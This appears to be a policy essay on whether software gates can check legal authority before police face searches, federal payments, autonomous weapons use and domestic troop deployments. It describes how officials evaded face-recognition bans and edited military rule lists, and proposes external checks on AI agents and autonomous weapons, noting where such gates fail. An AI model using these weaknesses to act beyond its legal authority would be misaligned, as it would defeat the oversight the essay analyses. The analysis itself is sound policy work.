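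Montana's 2023 law on police face recognition combines the stricter parts of the other laws. It bans continuous face surveillance, limits investigative searches to serious crimes, and requires a warrant, so a judge must find probable cause before police can search for a suspect.

| Law as enacted | What triggers the duty | Who decides, and on what test | Main searches without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
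| Washington, 2020 | Tracking over time; live or near-live identification | Judge, under the usual warrant standard; relevance is enough for missing or dead people | A single search of an image; urgent cases |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Nearly every police face search | Judge, on specific facts showing relevance | Identifying the dead; emergencies |
| Maine, 2021 | A search for an unknown suspect | Police, on probable cause of a serious crime | All permitted searches |
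| Montana, 2023 | A search to investigate a serious crime | Judge, on probable cause | Emergencies |

Washington's law, like the European approach, gives strong protection against live tracking but little against one-off searches. This is a reasonable choice in that live scanning examines everyone who walks past, most of whom have done nothing, while a detective's search begins with a particular crime. But a one-off search also compares a suspect's face with those of perhaps millions of licence holders, and an error can lead police to any of them. Massachusetts requires a judge's approval for far more searches, but the standard for approval is much easier to meet.

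Colorado's 2022 law follows Washington's pattern. Other states rely less on judges. Maryland's 2024 law does not require a warrant, but it limits searches to listed crimes and bars live identification. In 2022, Virginia replaced a near-ban with rules that include a minimum accuracy score for the software. Vermont prohibits nearly all police use, with an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years and let the ban lapse at the start of 2023.

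Several cities went further than their states by banning government use of face recognition. San Francisco was the first, in 2019, and Boston, Portland in Oregon and Minneapolis followed within two years. None of these state or city laws can stop federal agents from using face recognition, because federal agents answer to federal law.

### How police got around the restrictions

The best-documented evasions come from cities. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the city's ban. The police said none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, received results from at least 13 searches that officers in neighbouring Leander ran for them.

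San Francisco's drafters had foreseen requests to outside agencies. The ordinance forbids departments to obtain information from face recognition as well as to use the technology, so the requests violated it. The outside agency had no duty to refuse, and its software could not detect that the requesting officer was under a ban.

New Orleans is the most serious example. A 2022 ordinance let police use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to send images to trained examiners at a state centre. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that since early 2023 officers had instead received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 face recognition cameras. When a camera spotted someone on the group's watchlist, an app sent officers the person's name and location. The alerts contributed to at least 34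 arrests, including those of at least four people charged with nonviolent offences. The police superintendent suspended the automated alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper began asking about them.

These cities banned or limited the use of face recognition but did not have warrant rules, so the figures do not measure how often officers skip a required court order. The figures are also minimums, because they include only the cases that journalists could trace. An officer can write in a report that a suspect was identified "through investigative means", which gives a judge or defence lawyer no reason to ask whether an order was needed.

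### If the software demanded the order

None of the laws described here requires the software to check for proof of approval. Hungary's system comes closest in form, because the forensic institute gives unique identifiers to authorized staff and accepts requests only from them. The identifiers show who is making a request, but not whether anyone has approved the search. The AI Act will require remote identification systems to log the period of each use, the database, the images that matched and the people who verified the result. It does not require them to log the court's order. In most cases the act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which guards against mistaken identity but not against unauthorized searches.

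An external gate for face recognition would be easier to build than most. A court could issue its order as a signed electronic file containing the image to be searched, the database and an expiry date. Before running the search, the software would confirm the signature with the court's registry and check that the officer had uploaded the same image. For live use, the order could also list the cameras, and the system would stop when the order expired. The gate could establish whether an order exists and, for the most part, whether it covers the search, but not whether the facts the police gave the court were true.

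A software check of legal authority would work best where one body runs every search. Massachusetts sends requests to three agencies, so the state could install the check at the two it controls and ask the third, the FBI, to cooperate. A check inside one city's police department would not have stopped the searches in Leander. To prevent those, Leander's software would have to make officers state on whose behalf they were searching, then apply the rules of the requester's jurisdiction. A state law or a vendor's contract would have to require this.

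Exemptions would be the weak point. If a search for a dead person needs no order, an officer in a hurry can avoid getting one by selecting "deceased" from a menu, much as FBI staff sometimes recorded searches for Americans as searches for foreigners. The software could require supporting evidence, such as a coroner's case number. The European exemption for first identifications is harder to check this way because it depends on whether facts are "directly linked to the offence", which no registry records.

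Software that checked legal authority before each search would have allowed all of these searches under Hungary's 2025 rules, because parliament never required a judge to approve them. It would also have failed in New Orleans, where the cameras and the watchlist belonged to a private group outside the police system. To cover alerts from such a group, a law would have to bind the private operator as well as the police, or forbid officers to receive a match without a court order.

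## Appropriations law as a precondition for spending

Federal spending has had a compulsory authorization check for far longer than police face recognition has. Article I of the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", so a statute must authorize every payment. Before most payments go out, a certifying officer at the agency confirms that the payment is lawful, and can be personally liable for the money if it isn't. Software already does part of this checking. The law also forbids officials from refusing to spend what Congress ordered them to spend, but a check on payments cannot detect such refusals.

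### Purpose, time and amount

An appropriation limits what an agency may spend money on, how much it may spend and when. The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) would give the Army $56,052,343,000 for the pay, allowances and travel of active-duty soldiers in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2027. The Army could not spend this money on ammunition, use it for the following year's needs or exceed the stated sum. The same bill would keep $6,323,000 for a National Guard partnership programme available for longer, until September 2028.

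The time limit applies to obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, such as signed contracts. An agency that signs in time can pay the bill after the year ends, but it cannot commit leftover money to new projects. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon purchasing staff, broke this rule when it sent a federal prison-industries agency money for unspecified building repairs. That agency held the money past its expiry date and then committed it to new projects. The case appears in the *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

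Agencies must also stay within their apportionments. The White House Office of Management and Budget divides each appropriation into portions, by period or project, partly so that agencies do not run out of money before the year ends. An agency can have enough money from Congress and still exceed its apportionment. In September 2019 the Export-Import Bank's board approved a $5 billion loan for a gas facility in Mozambique earlier than planned, and the bank exceeded its apportionment by $4.884 billion.

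### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act makes individual officials responsible for obeying these limits. They may not commit or spend more than an appropriation or apportionment provides, or commit money before Congress has appropriated it. They also may not accept unpaid work, except in emergencies involving human life or property. Spending for the wrong purpose or in the wrong year violates the act if no other appropriation could properly have covered the cost.

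An agency that finds a violation of the Antideficiency Act must immediately report it to the president and Congress and send GAO a copy. The official responsible can face suspension without pay or removal. Criminal penalties apply only to knowing and willful violations, and GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) gives the maximum as a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. No one is known to have been prosecuted under the act, although it has carried criminal penalties since 1905.

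Of the nine violation reports that agencies filed in fiscal year 2025, seven stated that nobody had broken the law knowingly or willfully, and in four the responsible employees had already left their agencies. The only discipline reported was a verbal warning to an Army National Guard official after a $102 million overrun. In an earlier case, GAO recorded a three-day suspension for an employee who sent six work emails while on unpaid leave during a government shutdown. Discipline seems to depend less on the size of a violation than on whether the agency can attribute it to one person.

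Agencies also investigate themselves, often slowly. The Labor Department did not report a 2017 violation until October 2024. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counted at least four cases since 2005 in which an agency disputed GAO's finding of a violation and took no remedial action.

The act changes behaviour, most visibly during shutdowns, when agencies send staff home because they cannot lawfully let them work. Even then, a senior official's order can override the act in practice. During the 2018–19 shutdown, a senior Agriculture Department official ordered staff back to county farm offices. The department relied on the emergency exception for protecting property, but GAO later concluded that the exception did not apply.

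### The officer who owes the money

A certifying officer who signs a voucher, the formal request for payment, takes responsibility for it. The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 3528* requires the officer to repay any payment that the law prohibits or that is not a legal obligation under the appropriation charged. GAO has held that this covers mistakes of law as well as fact. The sums can be small, as in GAO's *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007), which concerns a request to relieve one officer of liability for four improper purchases totalling $402.81.

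A certifying officer who is unsure whether a payment is legal can ask the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to rule on the voucher before certifying it. GAO has said that following such a ruling is the officer's only complete protection from liability. The Justice Department disagrees. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1991 that the Comptroller General cannot constitutionally relieve certifying officers of liability and that asking GAO for a ruling does not shield them, according to a training aid from the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The office pointed them instead to legal opinions from the executive branch, which is also the branch seeking to make the payment.

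The law on certifying officers is the closest existing model for an authorization mandate. It makes a specific official responsible for checking that a payment is legal, requires that official to repay the money if the payment was improper, and lets them get a ruling when the law is unclear. An AI agent has no money, so a human would have to remain liable for what it certified. Automation could weaken that liability. When GAO decides whether to excuse an officer, it considers whether the error was apparent and whether the agency's procedures were adequate. An officer who approved ten thousand vouchers prepared by a machine could plausibly argue that one bad payment was impossible to spot.

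### One purchase from contract to payment

In September 2021 the Agriculture Department bought tracking devices and software for its conservation service's vehicles, at a cost of $2,556,031. A federal purchase like this one normally goes through five steps:

1. Congress appropriates money to an account, here one called Conservation Operations, and the budget office apportions it.
2. A contracting officer signs the contract. This creates the obligation, and the accounting system sets the money aside.
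3. The supplier delivers and sends an invoice, which staff compare with the contract and the goods received.
4. A certifying officer reviews the voucher and certifies it.
5. The Treasury pays the supplier and charges the account.

The purchase was unlawful because Congress had barred the department from committing more than $25,000 to an information technology project without written approval from its chief information officer. Staff had sent the trackers through the process for other goods, so nobody asked for the approval. The department identified the problem at the end of 2023. Software checking the account at the second step would not have caught it. The account existed and had enough money, and it was still open because the department signed on 29 September, a day before the fiscal year ended.

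| Test | What software can settle from data | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the account code is valid and matches the programme named | Whether this expense fits the words Congress used |
| Time | Whether the account was open on the date of the obligation | Whether the need really belonged to that year |
| Amount | Whether the recorded balance and apportionment cover the cost | Whether a commitment missing from the records should count against the balance |
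| Attached conditions | Whether a required approval or notice is on file | Whether the condition applies, as with the trackers |

Congress often attaches conditions to money, as in the last row, and could do the same to regulate AI. Three of the nine reports from fiscal year 2025 involved a failure to obtain an approval or send a notice. In one, the National Science Foundation spent $38,666.73 on equipment for its director's office without first notifying Congress, which the law required for spending above $5,000. A model could read the purchase description and suggest which conditions might apply, and an external gate could then block the purchase until the required approval or notice was on file.

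A check at the moment of payment comes too late to prevent most of these violations, because an official breaks the Antideficiency Act by signing a contract that the appropriation does not cover. An AI purchasing agent would need a check before it placed an order as well as before it paid. The check would also have to block orders whenever it could not read the balance. The National Guard's overrun happened after the system that monitored its bonus payments went offline and state units kept committing money.

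### New controls at the Treasury

Most federal agencies pay through systems run by the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, so a check there can cover much of the government. The White House's *Protecting America’s Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, an executive order of March 2025, requires certifying officers to follow the Treasury's checks before they certify a payment. The main tool is Do Not Pay, a set of databases for spotting improper payments. Miskell (2026), testifying to Congress for the Treasury, said only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps to use all of the Do Not Pay databases in fiscal year 2024, and blamed legal and administrative barriers and a lack of interest from agencies.

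By October 2026 that share was 99%, and the Treasury said its new safeguards had verified more than $3.7 trillion in payments over the year (*Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs*, 2026). These figures show that a single office can add a check to most federal payments within about eighteen months. But the new controls mainly concern the recipient, such as screening for people who have died or comparing a business with company registration records. A living recipient with a genuine bank account can still receive money that Congress never appropriated for that purpose.

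Some changes come closer to checking legal authority. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that payment requests must include the appropriation account code, which agencies had often left blank. The U.S. House later passed H.R. 8463, which would let the Treasury return vouchers that fail its checks. House bill text in the 2026 Congressional Record would require a voucher's appropriation to be available for the purpose described. A payment check could then compare the appropriation with that purpose, but the agency requesting the money would still write the description.

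David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left in January 2025 after resisting DOGE's access to the payment systems. A group of states sued, and federal judges in New York temporarily barred DOGE staff from the systems, then allowed some back after training and vetting. The Treasury admitted that it had mistakenly given one DOGE employee permission, briefly, to alter one system as well as read it. In April 2026, GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* concluded that the department's safeguards were still incomplete. Anyone who can edit a payment gate can remove its checks or add new ones, so a mandate would have to control who may change the software.

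### Refusing to spend

An impoundment occurs when the president or an official delays or withholds money that Congress has provided. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the 1974 act of that name allows impoundments only in limited circumstances and only after the president sends Congress a special message. The president can delay spending for a few listed reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not past the end of the fiscal year. The president can also propose canceling the money, known as a rescission, and withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the agency must make the money available.

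GAO lists ten recent decisions under the act, nearly all from cases in 2025. It found violations in four, no violation in four and some of each in two. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, accuses GAO of partisanship, but that charge fits poorly with this record.

The sharpest dispute is over "pocket rescissions", proposals to cancel funding made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. President Trump used one in 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. On 25 September 2026 he proposed cancelling $810 million from health, education and other programmes, five days before the fiscal year ended and while the House was away until after the election. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports the White House's argument that the 1974 act does not expressly prohibit the tactic. GAO replied that the act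 requires agencies to make the money available unless Congress cancels it. GAO has the better reading, since otherwise a president could cancel any expiring appropriation by waiting until September.

Nobody has yet enforced GAO's reading. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the foreign aid cuts stand while litigation continued, saying the administration had made a sufficient showing that the act did not allow the lawsuit, though this was not a final ruling. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2026) notes in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* that the act authorizes only the Comptroller General to sue. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that GAO had not sued by mid-November, when Trump nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, to a 15-year term as Comptroller General. A Senate committee advanced the nomination on 1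 December, but Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* that the retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of a group confirmation vote.

### Why a payment gate misses impoundment

A payment gate acts only when someone submits a payment, but an impoundment may involve no payment. The health department laid off the staff who administered research grants at one of its agencies, and the agency then awarded fewer grants. In October 2026, GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* found that this was an unlawful impoundment. An official could get the same result by telling an AI grants agent to give the applications the lowest priority.

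An automated gate can also make it easier to withhold funds. The Environmental Protection Agency had committed over $1.5 billion to community grants when it decided in early 2025 to end the programme. It paused payments and later terminated the grants, and GAO found both steps unlawful in *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. With such a gate, an official could stop a similar programme by changing one setting, and the rejected payments would look like ordinary failed checks.

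To catch an impoundment, software must compare an agency's spending with the money and time it has left. GAO already makes this kind of comparison. CBS News' *Trump administration violated the law by withholding some Head Start funds* reports that in 2025 GAO found the health department had unlawfully withheld money from Head Start, a programme for young children, after payments slowed sharply between January and mid-April. When the federal museum and library agency ignored its questions, GAO relied on public spending data and court records, according to GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025). Software could run the same comparison every day and warn Congress months before the money expired.

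Slow spending can signal a violation but does not prove one, because the act permits delays from the ordinary running of a programme. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) found a violation partly because the department had held back school energy grants for policy reasons, which a spending total would not reveal. The Education Department published no invitation for new applications to a campus childcare programme in fiscal year 2025, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Education* found no violation. The department had committed money to the programme at the usual rate, and Congress had left the department free to spend the larger appropriation that funded the programme on other higher education programmes.

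## Military approval rules for autonomous weapons and domestic deployment

The US military needs approval from senior Pentagon officials to build a weapon that picks its own targets, and approval from a commander to use it in a strike. A Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, governs the weapons review, and Congress has been debating in 2026 whether to make that policy law. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the military from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. In 2025, several courts considered whether President Trump could lawfully send troops into American cities.

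### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many homing missiles, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

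The directive's requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment does not mean that a person must approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. It also said human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control. A commander who released drones to destroy any tank inside a marked area for the next two hours could satisfy the directive without seeing any of the tanks.

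The engineering requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. This is close to an authorization check because the weapon must compare its next action with limits a person set. Its controls must also show trained operators what it is doing and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off.

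Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must approve fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review.

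Many systems are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided these defensive systems target objects and not people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. This last exclusion probably matters most for AI, because software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive even if an officer spends only a few seconds approving each recommendation.

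The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, and reports on that year's bills mention no later revision. A House subcommittee's draft defence bill, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a section on updating the policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update, because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without Congress, but a 2023 statute requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

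### Approving a strike

Even after a weapon passes both reviews, the chain of command must authorize its use in an attack. That chain runs from the president through the defense secretary to commanders in the field. Rules of engagement set out who may authorize force, against which targets and in what circumstances. They often reserve the riskiest decisions for senior leaders.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. An external gate could enforce a rule like this by holding each strike until the secretary signed off electronically. But the gate would have to rely on the estimate of civilian deaths it was given, and a planner who wanted to avoid the delay could enter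 30 or fewer.

Software could check much of a strike approval, including whether the approving officer has the necessary rank and delegated authority, whether the target matches the one in the order, and whether the approval has expired. Checking whether the strike is lawful is harder. Software that checked only for valid orders would have allowed the American attacks on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025. Those strikes had approval from the top of the chain of command and a favourable opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but many specialists in the law of war called them unlawful killings.

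AI already influences strike decisions indirectly. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that US forces use it in the war with Iran to process large volumes of battlefield intelligence. General Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. But a commander can be responsible for a decision without having examined the evidence for it, and several of the 2026 bills try to make commanders do more than sign an approval.

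### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would put the directive's central phrase into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would effectively ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment."

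The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition and describes how the committee tried to supply one. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would record the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, add testing criteria, create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

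Moving the review from a directive into a statute would prevent a defense secretary from abolishing it unilaterally. The targeting records would help investigators determine whether a weapon stayed within its commander's limits. But the controls described would let a person stop an attack already under way, and would not require the weapon to wait for approval before attacking. An operator supervising fifty drones might notice an unauthorized attack only after it had happened.

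The committee drew largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A draft from Senator Coons's office (2026) would require the Pentagon to keep a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", so someone would still have to recognize the illegal behavior in time. The committee also borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. His office's text of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) refers to people supervising and stopping a system, "guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". If that qualification became law, the Pentagon could argue that a weapon built without a way to intervene did not need one.

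Enforcement would also depend on money and staff. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request proposed cutting that office by two-thirds. One expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) called codifying the directive necessary but insufficient and asked for details that would make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial."

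### The House bill and three Senate alternatives

In July, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett proposed a rule closer to an authorization check. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), published by Beyer's office, would make the Pentagon identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. For the first five years, someone would also have to verify every target using a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence."

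The bill covered in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. This is looser than the article's description of the bill as ensuring that humans make the final decision to use lethal force, because the word "or" would let the Pentagon choose oversight without approval. The verification rule has a similar weakness. A report that an AI system drafted and an analyst lightly edited might count as not exclusively AI-generated, even if it relied on the same sensor data as the original target recommendation. Requiring an independent source would fix this.

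The House bill has two features worth copying. It specifies who is accountable for each use of force, much as spending law makes a certifying officer accountable for each payment. It would also require the Pentagon to report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give Congress evidence of how much the checks hinder military operations. The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons, because they often have to fire faster than a person can decide.

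Three other Democratic senators also introduced bills. Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over force that involves AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to systems that the directive exempts from senior review. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit lethal strikes by autonomous weapons without human authorization. However, *AI Guardrails Act*, from her office, explains this as humans setting the limits within which AI may use lethal force. On that reading, one authorization could cover many strikes.

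| Proposal | What a person must do | Main checks and prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment and be able to intervene | Review before development and fielding; targeting records; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Oversee, approve or be in the loop for lethal uses | A named responsible person; a second source for each target for five years |
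| Schiff | Keep ultimate authority as the designated commander | Targeting records; new reviews after major AI changes; protection for whistleblowers |
| Gillibrand | Approve "high-consequence actions" at a senior level | Limits on AI in nuclear operations, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
| Slotkin | Authorize lethal force by autonomous weapons | No AI nuclear launch; no domestic mass surveillance |

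### What survived by December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 7 December. The committee's text remained in the Senate's defence bill, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote on 14 July to begin debate on the bill fell short of the 60 votes required, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats blocked the bill to protest against the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

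The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The bill requires the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons. This gives Congress less control than the Senate's approach, because the Pentagon would write the new rules.

On 7 December senators were about to release the text of a final defence bill and wanted to combine it with a short-term funding measure. Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026) reports that House leaders preferred to deal with the funding first. Until the text appeared, nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the Senate's rules on human judgment or the House's instruction to update the policy had survived. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

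### The case for flexibility

The Pentagon bases its case on the variety of situations in which it might use autonomous weapons. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, and an enemy may jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A single statutory rule on human approval could make either system useless, whereas the directive lets officials set a different level of human judgment for each weapon. The Pentagon can also revise a policy more quickly than Congress can amend a law.

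This argument is strongest for missile defence, which the House bill exempts, and weakest for planned strikes, where staff may have hours or days to record an approval and check a second source. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon act without live contact, but a commander could still approve the target type, area and time limit before launch, and the weapon could carry that approval.

The department can also use this flexibility to loosen its own rules, and it is under pressure to move fast. In June, Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon also wants its AI suppliers to accept any-lawful-use clauses, which override the suppliers' own restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating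 by October 2027.

Creating an Autonomous Warfare Command requires authority from Congress. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo in which the project's leaders say that if legislation does not arrive, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Existing law may well allow much of the preparatory work. Still, the leaders treat missing legislation as something to work around, and a rule requiring AI to check legal authority would have to withstand the same attitude.

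### The ban on soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress has "expressly authorized" it. The name is an old term for the people a sheriff could summon to help keep order. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but historians know of only a handful of prosecutions since the act passed in 1878. The act covers National Guard troops only while they are under federal control rather than the command of their state governors.

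Courts have generally treated arrests, searches and crowd control as law enforcement, and have allowed soldiers to lend equipment or give advice. Other statutes let the military share some information with police. If a military AI system identified protesters in drone footage and sent their names to the police, the government could call this information sharing, even though the system had done most of the investigative work. Schiff's bill would address this gap by applying its limits on profiling and data collection to the military's support for other federal agencies. The Senate committee's text would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association considers its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

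The best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. The president can use troops to suppress an insurrection if a state asks for help. The president can also act without a request after deciding that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or that a state is failing to protect people's constitutional rights against violence. In each case the president must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. President George H. W. Bush used the act during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, at the request of California's governor.

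### The deployments of 2025

Trump relied on a different law, Section 12406 of Title 10, when he sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 after protests against immigration raids. It lets the president take control of National Guard units in an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". California sued, and an appeals court ruled that judges could review the president's decision but had to defer heavily to it. The court let him keep control of the troops.

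In September, after a trial, the federal judge Charles Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up traffic blockades and security perimeters and helping with crowd control. Their training materials listed twelve law enforcement tasks they were not allowed to perform. Senior officials then told them that four of these, including crowd control and traffic control, were allowed under a "constitutional exception". Breyer found that no such exception existed. The appeals court put his ruling on hold.

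Any automated system that takes its rules from the chain of command could fail in the same way. A gate programmed with the original twelve prohibitions would have blocked the unlawful tasks, but an official with permission to edit the list could have removed four of them, citing the same legal theory.

In October the judge Karin Immergut blocked a National Guard deployment to Portland, Oregon, and wrote that the president's assessment of conditions there was "simply untethered to the facts." Her first order covered only Oregon's Guard, so the administration sent troops from California. She issued a second order the next day that covered the Guard of every state. Software that compared the California deployment with the wording of the first order would have found no conflict.

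On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court left a planned deployment to Chicago blocked. It interpreted "regular forces" in section 12406 as probably meaning the professional military, so the president could use that part of the section only where the military could lawfully execute the laws. The government had not identified any authority for soldiers to do so in Illinois. The ruling was preliminary, but it makes section 12406 much less useful as a way around the Posse Comitatus Act.

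Trump then announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and the troops under federal control had left by late January 2026. The appeals court had not yet issued a final ruling on Breyer's decision. In Washington, D.C., where the president commands the local Guard directly, another appeals court had allowed the deployment to continue during the litigation.

### What software could confirm about a deployment

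A military AI system operating inside the United States could start from the act's default and refuse to help with arrests, searches or crowd control. To override the refusal, an officer would have to identify the law that authorizes the task and supply the official document that law requires.

| Legal route | What a record can show | What a record cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrection Act, with a state's request | A request from the legislature, or from the governor if it cannot meet; the president's proclamation | Whether there is an insurrection against the state's government |
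| Insurrection Act, without a request | The president's proclamation | Whether ordinary law enforcement has become impracticable, or the state is failing to protect rights |
| Section 12406 | An order to the Guard, issued through the governor | Whether there is a rebellion, or the regular forces are unable to execute the laws |

A system that required a proclamation under the Insurrection Act before helping with crowd control would have refused to help in Los Angeles in 2025, because the president had issued none. Checking only that an order existed would have achieved much less, because Trump's June 2025 memorandum cited a real statute but named no city or state. It applied wherever protests against federal immigration work were happening or were likely to happen, so almost any location would have matched its terms.

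A false proclamation would pass the authority check. If a president declared that a quiet city was in rebellion, the system would find a genuine, signed proclamation. It could compare the claim with police logs or news reports, but overruling the president on that basis would require a judgment that even courts approach cautiously. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that only the president could decide whether an emergency justified calling out the militia. Later courts have allowed some review, and in 2025 judges who looked at similar facts disagreed about how much to defer to the president.

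A more modest design would leave the factual dispute to the courts and make the system obey their rulings promptly. The system would need an official feed of both court and presidential orders, and it would need to handle rapid reversals. On 12 June 2025, Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the California Guard to the governor, and the appeals court suspended that order the same evening. A person would still have to translate each ruling into instructions for the system, including rulings as narrow as Immergut's first order.

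## Turning legal preconditions into rules a machine can check

Software can check a warrant if the court supplies it as data that can be compared with a request. The phone number, dates and judge's signature are easy to convert into such data. Probable cause and proportionality are harder to convert because someone has to weigh evidence to decide them. The law behind the check can also change, as it did in June 2026 when the US Supreme Court ruled on police access to phone location records. An external gate can therefore handle the routine parts of an authorization check, but a person or a capable model has to handle the rest.

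### A warrant as data

Suppose a detective in a fictional county asks an AI agent to obtain a month of location history for one phone. A judge has signed a warrant for it, and the court has entered the warrant in an electronic registry. The entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing court | Alder County Circuit Court | A list of courts that can issue this kind of warrant |
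| Warrant number | 2026-0417 | The court's registry |
| Signature | The judge's digital signature | The key the court has published for that judge |
| Target | One phone number | The number in the request |
| Data type | Location history | The data the agent asks for |
| Data dates | 1–30 September 2026 | The period the agent asks for |
| Expiry | 20 October 2026 | Today's date |

The data dates limit which records the police can have, and the expiry date limits when they can ask for them. A program that checked only the expiry date would hand over August's records on 10 October.

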